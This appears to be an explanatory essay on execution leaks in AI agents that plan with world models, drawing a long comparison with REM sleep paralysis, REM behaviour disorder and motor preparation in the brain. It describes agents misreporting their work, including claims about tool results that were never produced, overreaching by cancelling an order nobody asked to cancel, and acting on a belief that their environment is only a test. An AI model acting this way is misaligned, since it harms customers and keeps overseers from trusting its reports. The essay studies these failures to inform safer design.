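# Keeping simulated actions from becoming real ones in AI agents that plan with world models

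## What a world model is, and what it means for a simulated action to leak

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching a website, editing a file, sending a payment or moving a robot's arm. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. Some agents also simulate an action before taking it, using a world model. A world model is a learned model that predicts what state or observation will follow from an action. The agent gives it a candidate action and uses the predicted result to decide whether to act for real. A simulated action is one that the agent represents only to predict its result. This method depends on simulated actions having no effect outside the simulation, but nothing in the action itself guarantees that.

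Researchers use the term "world model" more loosely than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is or what it should predict, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes video generators and learned simulators under the term. The kind useful for planning is what Zhu calls action-conditioned. It estimates *p*(next observation | history, action), the probability of each next observation given what the agent has seen and done so far and the action it is considering. A model that predicts the next frame of a video without taking the action as an input is little help in choosing between actions, because it averages over whatever the people in its training videos did.

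Each prediction covers one step. To look further ahead, the agent adds the predicted observation to its history, picks another action and queries the model again (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026, *False Prophets*). The resulting chain of simulated actions and predicted results is called a rollout. Inside a rollout, the agent has to treat predictions as facts, because each step builds on the last. Long chains are less trustworthy than short ones. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models, all since superseded. When shown the true next screen of a computer task beside a decoy, the models picked the true one 77% to 86% of the time. When they had to plan a whole procedure, their plans matched the documented one in only 50% to 65% of cases, though the two tests differ in more than length.

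### How a shopping agent plans

Suppose a customer who has ordered a grey kettle for £40 asks a shopping agent what it would cost to cancel that order and buy a £52 steel one instead. The customer has only asked for a price, and nobody has told the agent to cancel anything.

The agent reaches the shop through tool calls. A tool call is structured output in which a model requests an operation, such as `cancel_order` with an order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs the operation itself. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. A cancellation request is therefore harmless until software acts on it, and a simulated request can have the same text as a real one.

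Planning then runs as a loop.

1. The agent proposes candidate plans. It could cancel now and buy the steel kettle, or let the grey one arrive, send it back and then buy the steel one.
2. The world model predicts the results. Cancelling brings a £5 fee and so a £35 refund. Returning the kettle brings back the full £40, less £8 for postage.
3. The agent scores each rollout against the goal. The first plan costs the customer a further £17, the second £20.
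4. It chooses the first plan.
5. It commits, or it doesn't. To commit is to decide to carry out a plan that so far exists only in simulation. This customer wanted a figure, so the agent should report £17 and stop. If the customer then says "go ahead", the harness sends the real cancellation to the shop.
6. After any real action the agent observes what happened. The fee may have gone up to £10, in which case the agent adds that to its history and plans again.

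Mei and colleagues describe the middle of this loop. The agent proposes *m* candidate actions, the world model rolls each one out for *k* steps, a reward function *R* scores each rollout against the goal, and the agent executes the highest-scoring candidate. They have the agent simulate actions first because many real actions are irreversible or hard to undo, which rules out learning by trial and error.

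Designers differ on how many planned actions an agent should execute before replanning. Zhu describes the usual practice in control engineering, which is to execute only the first action of the winning plan, look at the result and replan. In *MCP-Cosmos*, by Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), agents instead planned a complete sequence of tool calls in simulation, then ran it on real tools. On 24 tasks, the best of these agents scored 44.8 overall, against 36.1 for an agent that simulated nothing. None of its real tool calls failed, while more than a fifth of the other agent's did. But it did less of what the tasks asked, scoring 32.8 on fulfilment against 46.8. Part of the reason is probably that the benchmark left out plan revisions during execution because they were expensive.

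The shopping agent needs the true price of the steel kettle while it plans, so it must have access to the shop before step 5. *Gecko* (2026) describes a simulator for agents' tool calls that handles this need by sorting the tools. In its retail test, which is much like the kettle example, look-ups go to the benchmark's actual database, and calls that would change something go to the simulator. Six of the 13 retail tools only read data. If the simulator also handled look-ups, it would have to make up the database's contents, which would drift from the actual ones. A planning agent may therefore make real and simulated calls within the same minute, and whether there is a leak depends on which of those calls change the world.

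### Three places to put the imagining

How easily a simulated action could turn real depends partly on where the simulation happens.

The oldest arrangement uses a separate learned network. Systems such as Dreamer, which came out of research on game-playing and robot control, compress the agent's observations into a list of numbers and predict how those numbers will change after an action. For the kettle shop, such a network would take the current state and the cancel action and output a state in which the order is gone. The shop's software couldn't interpret that output, but the input action can have exactly the same form as the action later sent to the shop or the motor.

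In the second arrangement, a language model is prompted to simulate the world. One prompt reproduced in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) begins "You are a world model" and asks for the next observation in the style of the environment's own output, so the text is designed to look like a reply from the shop. In Ganapavarapu and Patel's framework, the simulating function takes a tool call as a string and returns an invented response; later, the calls in the chosen plan go to the real tools. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) use a single symbol to choose between simulating an action and taking it. At each step their agent outputs a pair (*c*, *a*), where *a* is the action and *c* is either *W*, for the world model, or *E*, for the real environment. If *c* is *W*, the agent gets a prediction and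 the real state doesn't change, but if *c* is *E*, the same action takes effect. Both kinds of result go into one running record.

The third arrangement has no separate simulator. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to decide whether planning is worthwhile, write out proposed actions with their predicted results, and then issue a real tool call, all in one stream of text. The shopping agent might write "if I cancel, the refund will be £35", compare that with the other plan, and then issue a call. Only the format of the text separates the imagined cancellation from the actual one, so the harness has to parse it correctly.

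A single model can both act and predict the world because, as Zhu points out, it learns both through the same training task. The model is trained on a long record of alternating observations and actions to predict whatever comes next, so it learns to act when the next item is an action and to predict the world when the next item is an observation. A model that has just written a cancellation request can therefore also write the shop's reply, and will do so if the harness doesn't stop it and fetch the real reply.

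### Execution leaks, result confusion and mode errors

An execution leak is a simulated action that takes real effect. For example, the customer asks for a price, the agent simulates a cancellation to work out what it would involve, and the shop receives the cancellation. In the notation of Qian and colleagues, the agent meant *W*, but the real state changed.

The agent may never notice the leak. If it mistakes the shop's real reply for a prediction, it will tell the customer that switching kettles would cost £17, which is a good answer to the question, but the order no longer exists. Reading the conversation won't reveal this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In its example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the database holds a reservation.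 In the kettle leak, the reverse happens, and an order disappears from the database without the agent reporting any change.

Two other failures resemble a leak, but in both the agent meant to act. One is a bad prediction: the agent might predict a £5 fee, go ahead with the customer's approval and incur a £50 fee. The other is overreach: the agent might cancel on purpose because it guessed that the customer would want it to. The distinction matters for repairs because a better world model does not fix a leak. It can be hard to draw afterwards, since a single-stream agent's log may show a cancellation call without clearly indicating its purpose.

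Result confusion is treating a predicted result as if it had been observed. The agent simulates cancelling the grey kettle, loses track of the fact that this was only a simulation, and reports the kettle cancelled, although the shop has received nothing. The customer then gets a kettle they thought they had cancelled, or the agent goes on to buy the steel one and the customer pays for both.

The harm from a leak depends on how accurate the predictions are, and they can be poor. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) had language models simulate their own next moves in a text-based household game and checked each simulation against the game. About two thirds of the target objects that one mid-sized model imagined finding were not there. A smaller model predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. Yet simulating raised the mid-sized model's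 success rate over whole games from 81.3% to 90.3%. Chen and Chen argue that this was mainly because it made the model restate what it already knew about each option. Designers therefore have good reason to keep simulation even though its individual predictions are unreliable.

Several studies have found errors similar to result confusion. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without having run any tool in 0% to 42.5% of recorded runs, depending on the model. The models were mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the harness caused much of the problem: it accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output, then ended the run without executing the request. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) studied smaller open models diagnosing faults in cloud software.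 Its 16 kinds of reasoning failure include "simulation/role confusion", where a model takes pretend tool output as evidence. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, uses "execution hallucination" for agents that claim to have completed steps they never performed. These errors are related to result confusion more than instances of it, because an agent can invent a tool result without having set out to simulate one.

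A mode error is being wrong about whether one's actions are currently simulated or real. The shopping agent decides that the shop is a test copy, perhaps because the order numbers look too tidy, and cancels the order to see what happens. Every part of the harness works as intended and the call goes exactly where the agent sent it. What has failed is the agent's belief about where that is. (The opposite mistake, taking a test copy for the live shop, cancels nobody's kettle, though the agent may then promise a refund that isn't coming.)

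Agents do form beliefs about whether their surroundings are simulated. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, includes a scheme for classifying their remarks on the subject. One entry describes an agent that treated its environment as simulated, mostly because the clock moved forward with each tool call, but never treated the people or the data as invented. That agent was in a constructed scenario, so it was right. If an agent running a live shop suspected the same thing because of an odd clock, that would be a mode error.

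### Why compare agents with brains, and how much is known

In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a working model of the world, which they can run before acting, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* traces the modern term back to him. Like the shopping agent, the brain has to keep simulated actions from becoming real ones, because it uses much of the same machinery to imagine a movement as to make one. In vivid dreams it issues movement commands that would throw the sleeper out of bed if they reached the muscles. REM atonia, the near-complete loss of muscle tone in that stage of sleep, blocks most of these commands. It is an example of a gate, a mechanism in a brain or an agent that controls whether a command reaches the muscles or the outside world. Brains have relied on this gate for a very long time, and doctors have studied people in whom it fails.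 This doesn't prove anything about software, but it shows what a working gate looks like and what its failure looks like from outside.

There is little direct research on leaks in AI agents. Imgrund and colleagues say that even the broader study of world-model security is in its early stages and had no established taxonomy of threats before theirs. Qian and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate, reporting that agents misused predicted rollouts about 15% of the time. This is not a leak rate, because their definition of "misuse" includes misread simulations and endless replanning. Also, for the tasks that involved acting, their world model was an exact clone of the environment instead of a learned one. The rest of the evidence has to come from earlier work on parts of the problem in sleep medicine, the neuroscience of movement, and the engineering of dry runs and undo, and from tests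 of what agents do when they suspect that their surroundings aren't real.

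## How the sleeping brain blocks dreamed movement, and what follows when it fails

In sleeping mice, researchers have recorded the kind of movement command that REM atonia has to block.

Senzai and Scanziani (2024), in *The brain simulates actions and their consequences during REM sleep*, recorded from the superior colliculus, a midbrain region that issues commands for turning the head. In eight awake mice, 170 of the 350 recorded neurons changed their firing when the animal turned its head, and most of these "turn cells" fired more during clockwise turns. When many clockwise cells fired together, the mouse became 2.4 times as likely to turn clockwise. In REM sleep, the same cells still fired together in bursts about as strong and as long as those in waking, and slightly more often, but the head did not move.

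The commands still had effects inside the brain. A second probe, in the thalamus, recorded head direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points a particular way. Senzai and Scanziani used recordings from awake mice to train a decoder that reads the animal's heading from these cells, with an average error of about ten degrees, and then ran it on recordings from REM sleep. The decoded heading kept turning although the head was still, and its turns coincided with activity in the colliculus. Of 79 turn cells, 61 changed their firing around these virtual turns, and they tended to prefer the same direction as in waking. To test whether the colliculus caused the turns, the researchers injected a nerve-blocking toxin into its right side, which mainly drives anticlockwise turns. The decoded heading during REM sleep then turned mostly clockwise, through one full circle after another.

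So the sleeping mouse brain does much the same thing as the shopping agent does with its world model, using commands in the same form as real ones. No direct connection links the colliculus to the compass, so it is unknown how the command gets from one to the other. Senzai and Scanziani suspect that a copy of it travels through the brainstem or the cortex.

The brain needs to block a command to turn the head whether or not the mouse is dreaming. The textbook chapter *REM Sleep* gives reasons to doubt that mammals other than humans dream at all, one of which is that their cortex differs in structure from an adult human's.

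### From the brainstem to the muscle

Every command to a muscle passes through motor neurons, whose fibres run from the brainstem or spinal cord to the muscle. REM atonia, the muscle paralysis of REM sleep, acts on these cells. *REM Sleep at its Core* (Fraigne, Torontali and colleagues, 2015) traces the paralysis to a small cluster of neurons in the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. Anatomists call this cluster the sublaterodorsal nucleus in rodents and the subcoeruleus in humans.

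Most of the cells there that become active in REM sleep release glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons. Their fibres run down to the ventromedial medulla, near the bottom of the brainstem, where they excite a second set of neurons. These neurons send fibres to the motor neurons and release GABA and glycine, inhibitory chemicals that hold the motor neurons' voltage well below the level at which they fire. Commands to move can still reach the motor neurons, but they usually fail to make them fire, so the muscles stay slack.

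The block acts at the last step before the muscle, so it works on commands from any part of the brain. The cluster of neurons in the pons that triggers it also helps produce REM sleep, so the block comes on at the right time without the brain having to check whether each command belongs to a dream. Neurons in the midbrain probably suppress that cluster during waking and non-REM sleep, according to Héricé, Patel and Sakata (2019), in *Circuit mechanisms and computational models of REM sleep*.

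Researchers worked out this circuit largely by damaging parts of it. *Rapid eye movement sleep behaviour disorder* (Högl, Arnulf and colleagues, 2022) credits Jouvet and Delorme with producing the first cats that moved about in REM sleep. They did this in 1965, about 20 years before doctors recognised the disorder in people. Sastre and Jouvet later injected a toxin into various sites in cats' brains to find the source of the paralysis. When they destroyed the cat's equivalent of the subcoeruleus, the sleeping animals attacked, raged, fled and groomed themselves. These actions were organised, which suggests that the commands for them had been present all along.

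Such a lesion kills every type of cell in the area, so it can't show which type matters. Krenzer, Anaclet and colleagues (2011), in *Brainstem and Spinal Cord Circuitry Regulating REM Sleep and Muscle Atonia*, used a virus to disable a gene that neurons need to release glutamate. They injected the virus into the pons of six mice. In five of them it covered the sublaterodorsal nucleus on both sides, and all five lost continuous atonia, which lasted at most for the first one to three seconds of a REM episode. They twitched, jerked and jumped, and occasionally walked. In the sixth mouse the virus reached only the neighbouring nucleus, and the mouse kept its normal paralysis.

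Patricia Brooks and John Peever studied the other end of the circuit, where the inhibition reaches the motor neurons. The Society for Neuroscience's *Study Identifies How Muscles Are Paralyzed During Sleep* (2012) describes how they recorded from the chewing muscles of sleeping rats while blocking receptors on the motor neurons that drive those muscles. Earlier research had attributed the paralysis to one family of fast receptors for GABA and glycine, but blocking those left the rats paralysed. The muscles became highly active in REM sleep only when Brooks and Peever also blocked a second kind of GABA receptor, GABA-B, so the inhibition has a backup.

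GABA and glycine may not fully explain why muscle activity drops in REM sleep. *Revisiting Antagonist Effects in Hypoglossal Nucleus* points out that the combined block raised the jaw muscle's activity in REM sleep only to its non-REM level before the drugs. The relative drop in activity during REM sleep stayed about the same. If GABA and glycine alone produced that drop, blocking all their receptors should have abolished it. Fraigne and colleagues suggest that in REM sleep the motor neurons probably also lose some of the stimulation that noradrenaline, serotonin and other chemicals give them during waking, which would make them harder to fire even without active inhibition.

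### Medulla or spinal cord?

Researchers have argued for years about whether the inhibitory neurons are in the medulla, as described above, or in the spinal cord, next to the motor neurons.

Krenzer and colleagues provided some of the evidence that the spinal cord plays a role in REM sleep paralysis. In seven mice, they disabled the release of GABA and glycine in part of the spinal cord at neck level. The four mice with damage in the front part of the cord, where the motor neurons lie, twitched and jerked in REM sleep, mostly in the upper body. The three with damage further back did not. Unlike some mice with damage to the pons, none of the four walked in their sleep. Other experiments gave more direct evidence against a role for the medulla, because large lesions there had left the paralysis intact.

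Valencia Garcia, Brischoux and colleagues (2018), in *Ventromedial medulla inhibitory neuron inactivation induces REM sleep without atonia*, tested the two accounts against each other in rats. They first looked for inhibitory neurons that had recently been active, using a protein that neurons make after firing. In rats that had just had an unusually large amount of REM sleep, the medulla contained many such neurons, and in one part of it 82.5% of the active cells were inhibitory. In the lower spinal cord the figure was about 15%, but it rose to 78% in rats that had been walking on a treadmill, so the spinal cells seemed to have more to do with walking than with sleep.

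They then silenced the medullary neurons by giving seven rats a virus that stopped these cells from releasing GABA and glycine. Five control rats received an inactive version. A month later, the control rats' neck muscles were slightly less active in REM sleep than in the slow-wave sleep just before it (a ratio of 0.97), while the treated rats' were more active (1.36). On video, the treated rats made 7.3 movements per minute of REM sleep, and the controls made 0.8. With their eyes closed, the treated rats sometimes seemed to search the wood chips for food, or tried to run or jump. They moved normally when awake and in slow-wave sleep.

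Other groups had found no such effect. Valencia Garcia and colleagues argue that in one mouse study the injections mostly missed the part of the medulla with the most relevant cells. Another group switched GABA neurons in the medulla on and off, which changed the amount of REM sleep but not muscle tone. Héricé and colleagues think this group may have affected a neighbouring population that regulates REM sleep itself. Högl and colleagues cite a later experiment in which silencing the medullary neurons did make mice act out REM sleep. They treat the medullary route as established, although one of them, Pierre-Hervé Luppi, also worked on the rat study.

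The evidence now favors the medulla as the source of the inhibition. But the medulla alone doesn't explain why four mice in which it was intact jerked in their sleep, so the spinal cord may well add some inhibition of its own. The disagreement matters less for designing gates, because on both accounts the inhibition acts on the motor neuron, after every part of the brain that could have issued the command.

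### What gets through in healthy sleep

Even when REM atonia works normally, it does not paralyze the muscles the sleeper needs to breathe or those that move the eyes.

Eye movements during REM sleep give researchers a view of what the sleeper is simulating. *A cognitive process occurring during sleep revealed by rapid eye movements* (Senzai and Scanziani, 2022) found that the direction and size of a sleeping mouse's eye movements matched the changes in its virtual heading. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* describes similar evidence from a study of patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), who act out their dreams. Their eyes mostly moved in directions that fitted the actions they were performing. An output that can do little harm, such as eye movement, can be left unblocked and used to observe the simulation.

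Some twitches also get through the inhibition that blocks movement in REM sleep. The control rats in the medulla experiment made nearly one small movement a minute during REM sleep, each lasting about a third of a second. Fraigne and colleagues explain that twitches occur when short bursts of glutamate reach the motor neurons and briefly excite them despite the inhibition.

Many twitches during sleep are probably not fragments of dreamed actions, so counting every movement would overstate how often a simulated action becomes a real one. Twitches continue in animals after researchers destroy the fibres that carry commands from the motor cortex to the spinal cord, and Fraigne and colleagues produced excessive twitching by stimulating the red nucleus, a much older movement centre in the brainstem. In newborn rats, twitches even drive activity in the motor cortex, apparently helping it to develop.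 Högl and colleagues do take longer, coherent behaviour, such as the singing and speeches of some patients with RBD, as strong evidence that the motor cortex is involved.

### When people act out their dreams

In REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD), the block on movement fails during REM sleep, and the sleeper physically acts out dreamed movements. Högl and colleagues describe the typical dream as short, vivid and frightening, often with an unknown attacker. The sleeper yells, swears, punches, kicks or jumps out of bed, with closed eyes. These actions make sense as responses to the dreamed attacker, but the sleeper carries them out in the real bedroom. Fraigne and colleagues report that patients frequently injure themselves or the person beside them.

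Only a small share of the movements are violent. Most are minor jerks that are easy to miss without watching the video carefully. The treated rats showed the same pattern. Their muscle tone was too high in nearly every REM episode, but they moved during only about 6% of their REM sleep. When the block fails, commands get through to the muscles, but only strong enough commands produce visible movement. Someone who looked only for dramatic episodes would therefore think the block was working most of the time.

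The harm from losing atonia may also depend on what the sleeper dreams. In some studies, as many as 80% of RBD patients were men. Yet Högl and colleagues report that a survey of the general population found that men and women lose atonia equally often. Women with RBD tend to have less violent dreams and movements, so their partners may not notice and they may never see a doctor. This explanation is uncertain because the evidence on dream content comes mainly from people who already have Parkinson's disease.

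The main cause of RBD seems to be the loss of neurons in the circuit itself. Post-mortem and imaging studies have found cell loss in the subcoeruleus and the medulla, along with Lewy bodies, which are clumps of a protein called alpha-synuclein. In *Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Behavior Disorder and Neurodegenerative Diseases*, Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2020) also list injury to the pons, narcolepsy, antidepressants, alcohol and drug withdrawal as causes. When doctors can find no such cause, they call the disorder isolated or idiopathic. Högl and colleagues estimate that this form affects 0.5% to 1% of people over 60.

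Surveys that ask older people about acting out dreams give much higher figures, from 5% to 13%. Some of the people who report it probably have another condition, because severe sleep apnoea and night terrors can look similar to a bed partner. Many patients say they sleep well and don't know about their episodes, so doctors rely on bed partners' reports.

### Measuring the block directly

To confirm RBD, a sleep laboratory records the person overnight on video and measures brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity. In healthy REM sleep the muscle trace is almost flat. International guidelines recommend placing electrodes on the chin and on the forearm muscles that bend the fingers, and counting any activity in the chin and brief bursts in the forearms.

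Technicians divide the night's REM sleep into 30-second windows and calculate the share that contain such muscle activity. A share above 27% suggests REM sleep behavior disorder. With three-second windows, the threshold is 32%. The thresholds allow for some activity because healthy sleepers also twitch. The choice of muscles matters too, since leg recordings are worse at distinguishing patients from healthy people.

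These recordings can show that the block is failing before the sleeper acts out a dream. Valencia Garcia and colleagues note that some patients only lose atonia, while others also move abnormally, and suggest that the difference may depend on how many cells in the pons and medulla have died. A flat muscle trace is therefore better evidence of a working block than a night without movement, because a sleeper with a failing block may lie still simply because the brain sent no strong movement commands.

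Doctors disagree about how much to conclude from lost atonia alone. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's criteria require a sleep recording that shows the loss, but accept the patient's history as evidence of acted-out dreams. Newer guidelines from the International RBD Study Group require the laboratory to record at least one episode, which can be as small as a jerk that looks like part of a dream.

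Treatment mostly limits harm. Melatonin and the sedative clonazepam can make nightmares and movements weaker and less frequent, and patients often also need to make the bedroom safer.

### What lost atonia predicts

For most people with isolated RBD, the failure of the block is an early sign of a wider disease. *Risk and predictors of dementia and parkinsonism* (Postuma, Iranzo and colleagues), the largest study, pooled patients from 24 centres. Their average age was 66, and none had dementia or parkinsonism (the slowness, stiffness and tremor typical of Parkinson's disease) at the start. They developed one or the other at a rate of 6.3% a year. The Movement Disorder Society (2019) noted that every centre found a substantial risk.

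Results from other cohorts point in the same direction, but the numbers vary widely. *Neurodegenerative Disorder Risk in Idiopathic REM Sleep Behavior Disorder* (Iranzo, Fernández-Arcos and colleagues, 2014) reports on patients followed at a hospital in Barcelona, and the review *Longitudinal Studies of Sleep Disturbances in Parkinson's Disease* lists several smaller groups.

| Cohort | Patients | Share who developed a neurodegenerative disease |
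|---|---|---|
| 24 centres (Postuma and colleagues) | 1,280 | 73.5% after 12 years |
| Barcelona (Iranzo and colleagues) | 174 | 33.1% after 5 years, 75.7% after 10, 90.9% after 14 |
| Canada (in *Longitudinal Studies of Sleep Disturbances in Parkinson's Disease*) | 93 | 17.7% after 5 years, 40.6% after 10, 52.4% after 12 |
| United States (in the same review) | 26 | 80.8% during 16 years |

The estimates for ten years and beyond are less certain than they look because they rest on the minority of patients whom doctors had followed longest. Average follow-up was 4.6 years in the 24-centre study, and median follow-up in Barcelona was four years. People who reach a specialist clinic may also differ from those who never seek help. Still, even the lowest estimate is that about half of the patients become ill within 12 years.

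RBD is also common in people who already have Parkinson's disease. Baumann-Vogel, Hor and colleagues (2020), in *REM sleep behavior in Parkinson disease*, found it in 77% of 540 patients, though an analysis of several studies, cited by Zhang and colleagues, put the figure at only 42%. In the 2020 study, RBD affected more than 89% of patients with two other diseases that involve alpha-synuclein. It affected fewer than 15% of patients with two disorders that resemble Parkinson's but involve a different protein. This pattern fits the idea that alpha-synuclein disease reaches the paralysis circuit early as it spreads through the brain.

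In the 24-centre study, loss of atonia on muscle recordings was associated with a rate of later disease about 1.5 times as high, and poor performance on movement tests with a rate about three times as high. Suppressing the movements with a sedative would not treat the underlying disease. Similarly, if an AI agent carries out an action it was only meant to simulate, the cause can be worth investigating even when the action does no harm.

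### Paralysis while awake, and movement outside REM sleep

The block can also come on while a person is awake. In cataplexy, a symptom of narcolepsy, the person suddenly loses muscle tone but stays conscious. An attack may weaken only the face or make the whole body collapse for several minutes. The diaphragm and eye muscles keep working, as they do in REM sleep.

Fraigne and colleagues think that cataplexy is REM paralysis occurring while a person is awake. People with narcolepsy have usually lost the neurons that make hypocretin, a chemical that helps keep the brain's waking state stable. Laughter or surprise activates the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, which then inhibits some of the cells that suppress the paralysis circuit. Hypocretin normally counteracts this inhibition, but without it the circuit can switch on during waking. In support of this account, some patients go straight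 from an attack into REM sleep, and mice without hypocretin have fewer attacks after researchers damage the amygdala on both sides. Exactly what triggers an attack remains unclear.

Sleep paralysis is a milder and more familiar problem of the same kind as cataplexy. A person who is waking up or falling asleep briefly can't move, because the atonia of REM sleep overlaps with wakefulness. In both conditions, the blocked commands are ones the person means to carry out, so making the block stronger would not help. A gate has to open at the right time as well as close, and an agent would fail in the same way if its gate stayed shut after the customer said "go ahead".

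Sleepwalking looks like RBD but has little to do with this circuit. It happens in non-REM sleep, usually the deepest stage, when REM atonia is not active, so the block on movement hasn't failed. The sleepwalker has partly woken up, with some of the brain alert enough to open a door or go downstairs while the rest remains asleep. Doctors treat the two disorders differently, which is one reason they need an overnight recording to tell them apart.

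### The dreamer doesn't have to know

In *Eye Movements in REM Sleep Mimic Gazes in the Dream World*, an article about the eye-movement study, Marks (2022) reports that Massimo Scanziani, as a young diver, often dreamed he could breathe under water. Each time, he believed it until he woke up. He attributes this to the lack of sensory input that could correct the dreamer's belief.

The later mouse study suggests why the brain may need to cut off that correction. When an animal is awake, its brain can compare its predicted heading with sensory input and adjust the compass. In REM sleep, the same comparison would cancel every virtual turn at once, because the sensory input would show that the head had not moved. Senzai and Scanziani infer that the brain must mute the error signals from this comparison for the simulation to unfold. As a side effect, the dreamer loses the evidence that the turns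 are imaginary.

In the terms used for agents, the dreamer makes a mode error and also treats predicted results as observed ones. Neither mistake makes the dreamer act out the dream as long as the brainstem inhibits the motor neurons. This inhibition doesn't depend on what the dreamer believes, so it still works when those beliefs are wrong.

A simulation can also continue when the block is gone. Rats with silenced medullary neurons entered REM sleep as often as the controls, about 76 times a day, and their brain waves had the same mix of frequencies. Their episodes were shorter, at 1.3 minutes instead of 1.6, probably because the rats woke themselves when they hit the wall of the enclosure. When Krenzer and colleagues disabled glutamate release further up the circuit, in the pons, the brain waves of REM sleep again looked normal, but the mice had nearly 40% less REM sleep, broken into many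 short episodes. The cells there help to maintain REM sleep as well as to trigger the paralysis.

Brain waves don't reveal the content of a dream, so these experiments can't show that the animals' simulations stayed exactly the same when the block failed. But the failure was visible in the muscle recordings and video, while a brain recording alone would have given little sign of it.

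## How the waking brain holds back imagined movement, and when it does not

The waking brain has to hold back an imagined movement while it makes a real one, then release the imagined one as soon as the person wants to make it. A driver may picture turning left while steering right, and someone who imagines kicking a ball still has to stay on their feet. REM atonia would be useless here because it slackens nearly every muscle for minutes at a time.

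The brain can release a prepared movement very quickly. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compares reaches that monkeys made on a signal, reaches they started in their own time, and quick, almost automatic ones. All three began with the same kind of preparatory activity. In the quick reaches, this activity came only a few tens of milliseconds before the activity that drives the arm, so whatever keeps preparation from moving the arm must be able to stop doing so within that time.

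### Preparing a reach without making it

The motor cortex becomes active well before a movement starts. In a typical experiment, a monkey sees a target, waits for a signal and then reaches. During the wait, neurons in its motor cortex fire differently depending on the direction of the coming reach, but its arm muscles stay quiet.

Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Cortical activity in the null space* that the effects of this early activity on the muscles can cancel out, so the activity doesn't have to be weak to avoid causing movement. The standard explanation had been that it was a version of the movement command too weak to have an effect.

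The idea takes only a little algebra. Let *x* be the list of firing rates in the motor cortex, *m* the resulting muscle activity, and *W* the strengths of the connections between them, so that

*m* = *Wx*.

If the firing rates change by Δ*x*, muscle activity changes by *W*Δ*x*. When *W*Δ*x* = 0, muscle activity stays the same, however large Δ*x* is. The changes that satisfy this equation make up the null space of *W*. Kaufman and colleagues call these changes "output-null" and those that do affect the muscles "output-potent".

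Suppose two neurons drive one muscle equally, so *W* = [1, 1] and the muscle receives the sum of their firing rates. If both fire at 5, the muscle receives 10. If the rates change from (5, 5) to (8, 2), it still receives 10, because one neuron gains what the other loses. If they change to (8, 5) instead, it receives 13 and contracts harder. If another brain region receives the difference between the two rates, the change from (5, 5) to (8, 2) raises its input from 0 to 6. The same change in activity can therefore affect that region without affecting the muscle.

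With *n* neurons and *k* muscles, the null space has at least *n* − *k* dimensions. The motor cortex has far more neurons than the arm has muscles, so preparatory activity can vary in many dimensions without moving the arm.

The null-space account is appealing partly because it explains how a monkey can switch quickly from waiting to reaching. Connections between neurons don't change much within milliseconds, so *W* is effectively fixed, but the brain only has to produce a different pattern of activity. Kaufman and colleagues found that changes in motor cortical activity largely canceled out while the monkeys held still. The same mechanism seemed to work one step earlier, between the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, and the primary motor cortex. It accounted for most of the weakening of preparatory activity between those two areas.

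The account also does not require a separate set of neurons to shut the command off. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* found few or no inhibitory neurons that behaved like such a gate. They may still exist, since recordings could easily miss a rare or very small type of cell.

The two neurons' effects on the muscle cancel only if they are equal and opposite. If the second neuron's connection were a fifth weaker, so that *W* = [1, 0.8], the change from (5, 5) to (8, 2) would raise the muscle's input from 9 to 9.6. The circuit model in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* has a related problem. Its preparatory activity eventually settles into the null space, but early on it leaves that space and would make the hand drift unless something else blocked it. Designing the circuit with a penalty on early movement can prevent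 the drift, but the circuit then needs continuous feedback to keep its activity balanced.

Some experimental evidence also counts against the account. Lebedev (2017), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary with the same title as the original paper, argues that the model appears to contradict some earlier results. Darlington and Lisberger (2020), in *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, studied an area of the monkey's frontal cortex that helps the eyes follow a moving object. Activity built up there while the monkey stared at a fixed point, and it predicted the eye movement that followed. They count this as evidence against a null space. They suggest that the area instead sets a gain, meaning how strongly the eyes respond to motion. If eye speed is roughly the gain multiplied by the target's speed, the brain can raise the gain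 in advance without moving the eyes, because the product is zero while the target is still.

That works for tracking movements, which need a target to follow. It is less clear how it would help with reaching for a target already in view, so the brain may well use different methods for different movements.

### What escapes when people imagine moving

In motor imagery, a person mentally goes through a whole movement, such as a tennis serve, whereas a monkey waiting for a signal is only preparing to move.

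Magnetic stimulation shows how close the imagined command comes to the muscles. A pulse over the motor cortex makes a muscle twitch, and a bigger response means the pathway from cortex to muscle was more excitable. *Imagining is Not Doing but Involves Specific Motor Commands* (Guillot, Di Rienzo and colleagues, 2012) reviews studies in which the response grew while people imagined moving but kept still. It grew only in the muscles that the imagined movement would use. When people imagined bending and then straightening an elbow, the response in the biceps grew only during the imagined bending.

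Researchers disagree about whether any of the command reaches the muscles when no pulse is applied. Guillot and colleagues list 22 studies that found no muscle activity during imagery and 19 that found some. The disagreement goes back to the 1930s, when Edmund Jacobson recorded small contractions in people's arm muscles as they imagined bending an arm.

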